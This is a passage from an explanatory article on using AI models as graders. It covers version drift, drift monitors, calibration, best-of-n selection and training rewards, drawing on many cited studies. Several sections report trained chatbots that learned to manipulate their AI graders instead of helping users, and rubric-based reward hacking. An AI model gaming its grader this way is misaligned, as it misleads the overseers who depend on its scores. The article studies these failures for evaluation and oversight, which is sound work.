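In Sunkavalli's audit, five pairs of older and newer models from the same company scored the same Brazilian essays on the scale from 0 to 1,000. In the table, a positive change means the newer model is more lenient.

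| Update | Change in average score | Offset from people | Weighted kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | −101 to −56 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −56 to −189 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −127 to −147 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | −148 to −23 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
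| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | +30 to −40 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

Severity changed in all five cases by more than chance would explain. The direction was unpredictable, even within one model family. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next.

Before collecting the scores, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with people stays the same. The data refuted this. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement, changed by more than chance would explain in four of the five updates, and the result for the fifth was inconclusive. Tracking agreement alone would therefore have given some warning of most of these updates.

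Weighted kappa depends partly on the offset, so the changes in kappa don't show that the updates changed the graders' standards as well as their severity. In the table, kappa rose in the two cases where the offset shrank, fell in the two where the grader became even more severe, and stayed level when Llama went from slightly lenient to slightly severe. Correlation, which ignores the offset, changed by at most 0.03.

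Better evidence comes from the differences between versions on individual essays. If an update changed only severity, every essay's score would move by the same amount, apart from noise. Each version's score was the average of three runs, which for a typical grader leaves noise of about 35 points in the difference. The differences had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, depending on the update. Noise could explain much of the smallest figure but not the largest, so at least one update moved some essays' scores much more than others. Part of this variation may come from a change in scale compression rather than in standard.

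The five results apply to models on one company's servers, where changes to the servers' software could also have affected the scores. The cause makes little difference to a school that uses the scores. If the school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good classes, the second class would appear to have done 133 points worse. Sunkavalli found that calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removes this false decline on average, though any one school's correction could still be off by about 13 points.

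### Updates that change the order

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested more directly whether updates change how graders rank the work. Older and newer versions of three open-weight models scored proposals based on machine-learning papers. The researchers could fix the exact versions, so changes to a provider's servers could not affect the results. The shift is in standard deviations, and here a positive number means the newer version is stricter. The rank correlation is Kendall's, roughly the share of pairs that both versions put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

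| Update | Shift | Rank correlation between versions | Turnover in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.33 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.11 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.45 | 0.18 | 59% |

Some of this reordering is noise. Rank correlations between two runs of the same version were 0.68–0.82, except for the old Mistral, where the correlation was 0.34. All three correlations between versions were lower than the correlations between two runs of either version. Turnover was 12, 35 and 14 percentage points higher between versions than between repeated runs of the same version.

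Gemma's overall shift was small enough to be chance, but that average is misleading. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that the papers' reviewers rated weakest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated strongest. It seems to separate proposals that the old version had scored alike. A stretched scale could also produce this pattern, but then a straight-line adjustment of the old scores would reproduce most of the differences between versions, and it accounted for less than 8% of their variation.

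The change may well be an improvement. The gap between Gemma's average scores for clean proposals and for proposals with flaws that reviewers had identified grew from 1.00 to 3.92 standard deviations, and Qwen's grew from 1.88 to 3.17. A changed standard can be closer to the human one, and correcting the new scores to match the old ones would then undo the improvement.

Mistral's update went wrong in another way, giving 93% of the proposals the same score. Most pairs were therefore tied, and no correction could rank them. The new version still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished flawed proposals from clean ones. It also scored a set of code reviews without this problem. A grader therefore needs testing on the kind of work it will score, and its explanations are a poor guide to whether its scores are still informative.

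### How many items to rescore

Detecting a change in severity requires rescoring relatively few essays. Sunkavalli tested a monitor that scores the same essays with the old and new versions of a grader and applies a paired t-test to the differences. With 20 essays, it had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. The false-alarm rate was 4–6%.

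So few essays are enough because differences in quality between essays cancel when both versions score the same ones. If s is the standard deviation of the differences, the number of essays needed for an 80% chance of detecting a shift is roughly:

8 × (s / shift)²

With an s of 50 points, detecting a 19-point shift takes about 55 essays, and detecting a 10-point shift takes about 200. The number of essays a monitor needs therefore depends on the smallest shift that would affect a decision. Tracking weighted kappa is less efficient. With 20 essays, it had a 77% chance of detecting even the 133-point shift, and a change in kappa doesn't show whether the grader became stricter or more lenient.

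A provider may not announce an update, so companies that run AI products often check their graders continuously. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new score is a mistake because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that this practice raised an alarm in 75% of simulated runs where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. For each criterion and each direction of drift, it starts with a stake of 1. After each rescoring of an anchor item, it multiplies the stake by a number above 1 if the gap between the grader's score and the human score has moved in that direction, and by a number below 1 if it has moved the other way. A stake that reaches 100 raises an alarm. If the grader hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. With five criteria there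 are ten stakes, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often anyone checks.

Li tested this with chatbot answers, switching the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchor items and one rescoring for every five new answers, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs, typically after about 100 rescorings. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 answers, it detected the switch in only four runs.

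Rescoring too rarely can also lead people to blame the product for a change in the grader. When Li simulated a much stricter grader, the fall in scores was wrongly put down to worse answers in 98 of 120 runs with sparse rescoring, because the product alarm went off before the grader alarm. More frequent rescoring reduced this to zero. Waiting longer before deciding also reduces these errors. In a test where a real model received stricter instructions, the result from Li's monitor was wrong in this way in 29 of 120 runs after a wait of 50 more answers, and in 10 after a wait of 300.

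Li's design could probably use fewer rescorings if it compared each new score with the old version's score for the same item, as Sunkavalli does. Li compares each new gap with the average gap for the whole anchor set, so differences between items add noise. Comparing scores for the same item removes those differences and doesn't require human scores, which are needed only to find out whether the new version is closer to human scoring.

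Both monitors track the average score, so they can miss a change like Gemma's. When they detect a possible update, it makes sense to check first whether the new version's scores have bunched up, with most items getting the same score, then whether it reorders items more than a repeated run does, and only then whether the average has changed. Zhang and Yang propose checks in this order, using about 200 calls to the model. If the scores have bunched up, the new version is unusable for that task. If the order has changed, old and new scores aren't comparable, and any old work that matters for the comparison needs scoring again. A simple correction is appropriate only if the average alone has changed.

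The anchor items also have to resemble current work. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the newer model was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on 48 anchors, which included deliberately clean and flawed proposals, and 0.73 stricter on a larger pool. Each set has its own standard deviation, which may explain part of the gap. But the two versions also placed a larger share of proposals on opposite sides of the cutoff in the pool (33%) than in the anchors (12.5%). A correction fitted on the anchors reduced the pool's share to 19%.

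Published work is a risky anchor because a newer model may have seen it in training. Qwen 3.6 correctly identified 29% of Zhang and Yang's proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. The two versions' scores differed more on proposals that a model recognised, but those proposals were also older and better, so recognition may not be the cause of the larger difference.

### When people's standards move

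A fixed set of human scores can go out of date. Suppose an AI grader and human raters both gave the March essays an average of 70. In June the grader gives the same essays 70 again, but the same raters now give them 66. The grader's offset has gone from 0 to +4, although the grader hasn't changed. If we calibrate it on the new human scores, we will lower its scores by 4 points and may report that students have got worse.

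In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves. The AI-generated ideas in the second wave scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first, but a human-written idea that appeared in both waves rose by 0.44 points. After the researchers subtracted that rise, the second wave's AI ideas scored about 0.16 points lower than the first's, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to +0.45, which is too wide to rule out a real improvement. One repeated idea is also a weak basis for a correction, because people may have changed their minds about that idea alone.

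People may also come to expect more as AI improves. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where people can mark both answers as bad. A few old models stayed on the site unchanged, and the votes on them indicate that similar voters were more likely in 2024 to reject an answer people had accepted in 2023. Subtracting the change in these models' ratings also removed the drift from the ratings of other models, which the researchers hadn't used to estimate it. Training data that combines "acceptable" labels from several years therefore reflects several standards.

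Having two people rate part of each batch is a common safeguard. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) recommends it, along with keeping at least one rater the same across all batches and treating each version of an AI grader as a separate rater. Comparing raters this way shows when one drifts from another. But if all the raters become stricter together, the scores look the same as if the work had got worse.

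To detect a shared drift, people have to score old work again, mixed in with new work and without knowing which is which. This takes more repeats than researchers often include. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, and each unknowingly labelled 80 of them twice. One person called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. Among that person's repeats, two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it. That fits a lower threshold for annoyance, but two changes could easily be chance.

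If the repeats show a shift, the next step, as with an AI grader, is to check whether the order has changed too. If it has, the anchor set needs new human scores before anyone uses it to judge a grader. The old scores are still worth keeping with their dates, since they are the only record of the earlier standard.

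## What each kind of disagreement means for oversight

People use AI graders to decide whether a system is fit for release, how often it fails, which of several systems is best, what a system should learn, and which cases need a human reader. A constant offset ruins some of these uses and doesn't affect the others, but a different standard can damage all of them.

| Use | Effect of a constant offset | Effect of a different standard | Response to an offset | Response to a different standard |
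|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate with a cut-off | Too much or too little work passes | The wrong work passes, even if the amount is right | Move the cut-off | Settle which standard applies, then rewrite the criterion |
| Reported failure rate | The rate is too high or too low | The rate counts different failures | Correct the rate with human labels | Report each type of failure separately |
| Ranking of systems | None, if one grader version scores them all | Systems with the favoured features rise | Rescore old work after an update | Measure the preference and compare systems without it |
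| Reward in training | None, if the method compares answers within a group | The system learns the favoured features | None needed | Repair the grader first, and have people check outputs during training |
| Choosing cases for review | None, if people review a fixed number of the lowest scores | Faults that the grader likes never reach people | Review a fixed number | Add a random sample |

### What a constant offset leaves unchanged

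If a grader takes half a point off every answer, the better of two answers still gets the higher score, and so does the best of sixteen. The offset also drops out of GRPO, a common training method in which a system writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how they compare. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give the formula:

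relative reward = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 become rewards of −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22. A grader that is one point more severe gives 1, 2, 2 and 3, which produce the same rewards. Multiplying every score by the same positive number also leaves the rewards unchanged, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out, so uniform compression is harmless here. The difference in severity can also vary from prompt to prompt, because each answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt.

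This stops working at the ends of the scale. If the grader is two points too lenient and can't go above 5, the four scores become 4, 5, 5 and 5, and the rewards become −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The best answer then gets the same reward as the two middling ones. If all four get a 5, the system learns nothing from the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Suppose seven of eight answers get the same score and the eighth scores one level higher. The seven each get a reward of −0.35 and the eighth gets 2.47, the same rewards as if the eighth were right and the others wrong. The eighth answer gets this reward even if the extra level came from chance or from the grader's preference for bullet points.

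### Cut-offs and failure rates

Offsets distort failure rates most, proportionally, when failures are rare. Suppose scores follow a normal curve and 5% of a system's answers fall below a safety cut-off. A grader that scores everything half a standard deviation too low will fail 13% of the answers. If the true rate is 1%, the same grader will fail 3.4%. In that case, an update that made a grader this much stricter would make an unchanged system appear to fail more than three times as often.

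Moving the cut-off isn't always the best fix, even for a clearly lenient grader. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu built the answers to include some points and omit others, so the correct marks were known in advance. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the grader accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Its totals were 0.46 points too high on average, and its pass-or-fail decisions were right 90–96% of the time, depending on the pass mark.

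A gate based on these scores would pass too many answers. But pass marks move in whole points, so raising the mark by one would make the gate too strict by about as much as it is now too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five lines is a better remedy than changing the pass mark.

A high failure rate can also come from a different idea of what counts as a failure. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge chatbot answers on six yes-or-no criteria. The answers included 300 to requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 to requests involving violence, crime or self-harm. Pairs of graders agreed on whether an answer was safe about 92% of the time in the violent group, with a Krippendorff's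 alpha of 0.60. In the regulated group they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, no better than chance.

One grader could account for most of that result. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the regulated answers unsafe, explaining that an AI shouldn't give such advice. If five graders had called every answer safe and the sixth had called 79% of them unsafe, average agreement would be 74% and alpha would be −0.15. So we can't conclude from these figures that all six models have different ideas of safety, but a developer could still report a very low or a very high failure rate for the same answers by choosing a different grader.

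Lowering Haiku's threshold until its failure rate matched the other graders' would hide the question of whether a chatbot should give this kind of advice at all. Whoever runs the evaluation has to answer that question before calibrating the graders. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which grader is right.

The graders agreed much more about features a reader can identify in the answer. Alpha was 0.90 for whether a chatbot had refused a violent request and 0.03 for whether its answer was culturally sensitive. Individual graders were also inconsistent between languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the Hindi translation of one answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but called the English original safe even though it lacked them too. A difference in failure rates between two languages may therefore come from the grader rather than the chatbot.

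### Ranking systems and measuring the gap between them

When one version of a grader scores every system, its offset cancels out of the comparison, but a preference for some feature doesn't if the systems differ in how often they use it. Suppose people rate system A 0.1 points above system B, and the grader adds 0.5 points to any answer with bold text. If B uses bold text in 60% of its answers and A in 20%, the grader adds 0.3 to B's average and 0.1 to A's, which puts B 0.1 points ahead. Scoring more answers would reduce the noise and make the wrong ranking look more certain.

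Even a correct ranking can come with a misleading gap. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, where the grader's order was close to the human rater's, the average scores for overall usefulness were:

| | Raw code | Improved code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| AI grader | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The AI grader's scores and the person's would lead to the same choice between raw and improved code, but might lead to different decisions about whether the improvement is worth making, because the gap between the two versions is 2.8 times as large in the grader's scores. Most of that difference comes from the raw code, which the grader scored 1.7 points lower than the person did.

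A single rescaling wouldn't correct this, because the grader's gap was 1.1 times the human's for comment usefulness, 1.4 times for variable naming and 2.3 times for structure. Each criterion would need its own correction, fitted on both raw and improved code. The human scores are also a weak basis for these corrections. The rater had no experience of this kind of work, and when they rescored four of the pairs, only a quarter of the new scores matched the old ones.

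### How selection amplifies a different standard

Developers often have a system write several answers and let a grader pick one, a method called best-of-n. The grader's preferences then affect the result much more than you would expect from its average scores.

Suppose that among answers to the same prompt, the human and AI scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, and that the human scores measure the quality we want. With every quantity in standard deviations, the grader's score is:

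0.5 × human-judged quality + 0.87 × everything else

"Everything else" is whatever affects the grader's score but is unrelated to human-judged quality. Its weight of 0.87 is √(1 − 0.5²), which gives the grader's score a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 independent normal scores averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing by the grader's score therefore raises human-judged quality by 0.5 × 1.77, or 0.88, and everything else by 0.87 × 1.77, or 1.53.

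| Answers to choose from | Gain in quality if people choose | Gain in quality if the grader chooses | Rise in everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.53 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.03 | 1.79 |

If the rest of the grader's score is random noise, the only loss is in quality, and averaging several runs of the grader would recover some of it. If the rest of the score rewards flattery, the chosen answer will typically be more flattering than about 94% of the system's answers.

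The model makes a prediction that we can test. The share of the possible gain that a grader captures should equal its correlation with the reference scores among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured both for five graders on 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena:

| Grader | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain captured |
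|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

The match is close, though the reference scores came with the dataset and are only a proxy for true quality.

For every grader, the usual correlation, calculated across all prompts at once, was higher than the correlation within a prompt. Some prompts get poor answers from every system, and agreeing about those prompts raises the overall correlation without helping anyone choose an answer. In Landesberg's main test, on 5,000 prompts with four answers each, GPT-5 had an overall correlation of 0.47 but only 0.27 within a prompt, and captured 21% of the possible gain. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and the share captured to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling similar answers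 apart.

Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it tied 67% of pairs, compared with 16% in the reference scores. When Landesberg asked it directly which of two answers was better, the share of the possible gain it captured rose from 21% to 61%, so it could tell answers apart better than its tied scores suggested. But with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once.

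Correcting the graders' scale with isotonic regression raised their overall correlation by about 23% on average, but the share of the gain they captured fell by 0.3 percentage points.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the gain from selection rose from 7.8 points with four medical or scientific answers to 17.2 points with 40. This 2.2-fold increase is close to the 2.1-fold increase the normal model predicts. But another AI model, GPT-OSS-120B, measured the gains, and one of the two graders was GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family. An evaluator that shares the grader's preferences will count them as quality.

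The normal model also implies that quality keeps rising as the grader chooses from more answers. In practice, quality often rises and then falls, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) traces the outcome to competition between the highest-scoring right and wrong answers. Suppose 2% of a system's answers are useless but contain something that earns top marks. The chance of having at least one of these to choose from is 8% with four answers, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. A validation set of 100 random answers would contain only about two, so a grader with this flaw could easily pass its tests.

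### Training against a grader

Training repeats the selection thousands of times, so the system can learn to write answers it would hardly ever have produced before. A grader's agreement with people on ordinary answers is weak evidence that it will agree with them on these new ones.

Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-120B as the reference model in place of human raters. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, then used these models as graders to train three chatbots. Among the graders that scored without reasoning first, the largest had an alpha of 0.88 with the reference model. But the chatbots trained against such graders ended up getting nearly perfect scores from the graders and lower scores from the reference model. Larger graders delayed this drop but didn't prevent it.

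Graders that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the reference model's scores kept rising too. But when the researchers read 100 answers from one of these chatbots, they found that it had learned to manipulate graders instead of helping users. On a separate benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, this small model's creative writing beat the baseline in about 90% of comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Checking one AI grader with another would therefore have missed the manipulation.

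A more accurate grader reduces this kind of exploitation but doesn't end it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o mini agreed with a stronger reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, systems gained some credit during training for things the panel rejected.

GRPO's normalisation does not protect against a grader's preference. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proves that when a reward includes a term for length, that term keeps its full weight when answers are compared, even if they hardly differ in quality. Noise can turn a good answer's reward negative, as *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) explains. If the random error is as large as the real differences in quality, an answer one standard deviation better than its group of eight will get a negative reward about one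 time in seven. Such errors slow learning but, unlike a preference, don't push it in a consistent direction.

Coarse verdicts also waste training when answers tie. Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, training on the ratings produced a better system in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four tests of accuracy. The ratings created fewer ties, so more groups of answers provided a training signal.

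Correcting for leniency also doesn't work when a grader used in training has a different standard of quality. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser raised its score by imitating the grader's favoured keywords, which was easier than doing the task more precisely. The researchers tried rewriting a grader's prompt with stricter score definitions to curb leniency, and report that this failed. It is safer to look for such preferences before training starts. During training, people should regularly score fresh outputs, and training should stop if the grader's scores rise but the human scores don't.

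### Choosing which cases people review

If people review every case below a fixed score, an offset changes their workload. The grader that failed 13% of answers instead of 5% would send them about two and a half times as many cases. Reviewing a fixed number of the lowest-scoring cases keeps the workload constant.

A different standard of quality affects which faults people see. Suppose 10% of a system's answers are unsafe. Half of these contain threats, which the grader scores low, and half contain confident but dangerous medical advice, which it scores high. People who review only the lowest-scoring 10% of answers will find the threats but almost none of the medical advice, and may conclude that the grader works well. A random sample of 200 answers would include about ten with the dangerous advice.

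Another approach is to send people the cases where the grader seems unsure. Landesberg found that a small gap between scores poorly predicted where human help would improve the choice. Disagreement between repeated runs worked better, but it captured only about a quarter of the benefit of an ideal rule, and random selection remained a strong alternative for low-stakes work. Uncertainty also can't reveal a stable preference, because a grader biased toward flattery will reward it every time without showing uncertainty. Disagreement between several graders isn't enough either, because they often share errors.

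### Correcting too much and replacing too soon

Adjusting an AI grader to match people's failure rate can make it miss bad answers that it used to catch. Suppose people fail 50 of 1,000 answers and the grader fails 120, made up of the same 50 plus 70 with invented citations that people didn't check. Someone who assumes the grader is merely severe might relax its cut-off until it also fails 50. If the two kinds of bad answer have similar scores, the grader will then match people's failure rate but pass 29 of the answers that people failed and 41 of those with invented citations, all of which it used to fail.

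The opposite mistake is to retrain or discard a grader that only needed a new cut-off. In the ten-answer example, a team that looked only at exact agreement would replace grader A, which ranked the answers well, with grader B. Retraining can also change a grader's standard, so the team has to validate the grader again.

Overcorrection is usually more dangerous for safety work than an unnecessary replacement, because the agreement figures improve and nobody has a reason to look again. An unnecessary replacement wastes money, but a test on human-scored items will show that the new grader is no better. It can still be the worse mistake when a severe grader is blocking useful work and people are waiting for the replacement.

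A simple precaution before adopting a correction is to have experts read some of the verdicts it would reverse. In the example, reading 30 of the 70 extra failures would be enough to discover the invented citations. It also helps to store the grader's original scores and apply the correction separately, so that a mistaken correction can be undone.

### Work that people can't judge reliably

All these checks assume that the human scores are worth matching. As AI systems take on harder work, people may miss faults that a grader detects. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a serious fault, and reviewers find 12 of them. A grader that copies the reviewers agrees with them on all 100 programs but misses eight faulty ones. A grader that finds 18, including the reviewers' 12, agrees with them on only 94. Choosing the grader that agrees most with people would therefore favor the one that misses more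 faults.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer amplifies human error just as it amplifies a grader's. Suppose people's scores correlate at 0.7 with real quality, and a grader that imitates those scores perfectly picks the best of 16 answers. On average, its pick will be 1.24 standard deviations above the mean in real quality, but also 1.26 above the mean in whatever else pleases people, such as a confident tone.

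There are still good reasons to keep a human reference. Sometimes the grader is supposed to predict people's reactions. People are also a partly independent check. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the manipulation that fooled two AI graders was obvious to a person who read the answers. Human scores can often be improved by giving experts enough time and smaller questions that they can check.

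Where human scores fall short, researchers can check graders against outcomes by running code, comparing forecasts with events, or building answers with known marks, as Zhu did. These tests need to be hard enough for graders to make mistakes. On an earlier version of Zhu's test, scores from graders in the same model family had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 with the correct marks, which left no errors to study.

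Outcome checks can also mislead. In the study of decompiled code, one run put the improved programs about 20 percentage points behind the raw ones because of bugs in the testing software. The software couldn't link functions the AI had renamed, and it mishandled comments the AI had added, though the prompt had asked for both changes. The researcher looked for the bugs only because such a large gap seemed implausible. In a later run, 77 of 125 raw programs passed their own tests, compared with 75 of the improved ones. Only four pairs had different results, too few to show whether improving the code had affected its correctness.

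Tests like these also measure whether code works, while the human rater and the AI grader were scoring how useful it was to read. A grader can judge one well and the other poorly, so its scores need to be compared with separate measures of each. If the grader predicts test results better than people do, adjusting its scores to be closer to human scores would make it worse at finding faults, even if people are still better at judging readability.
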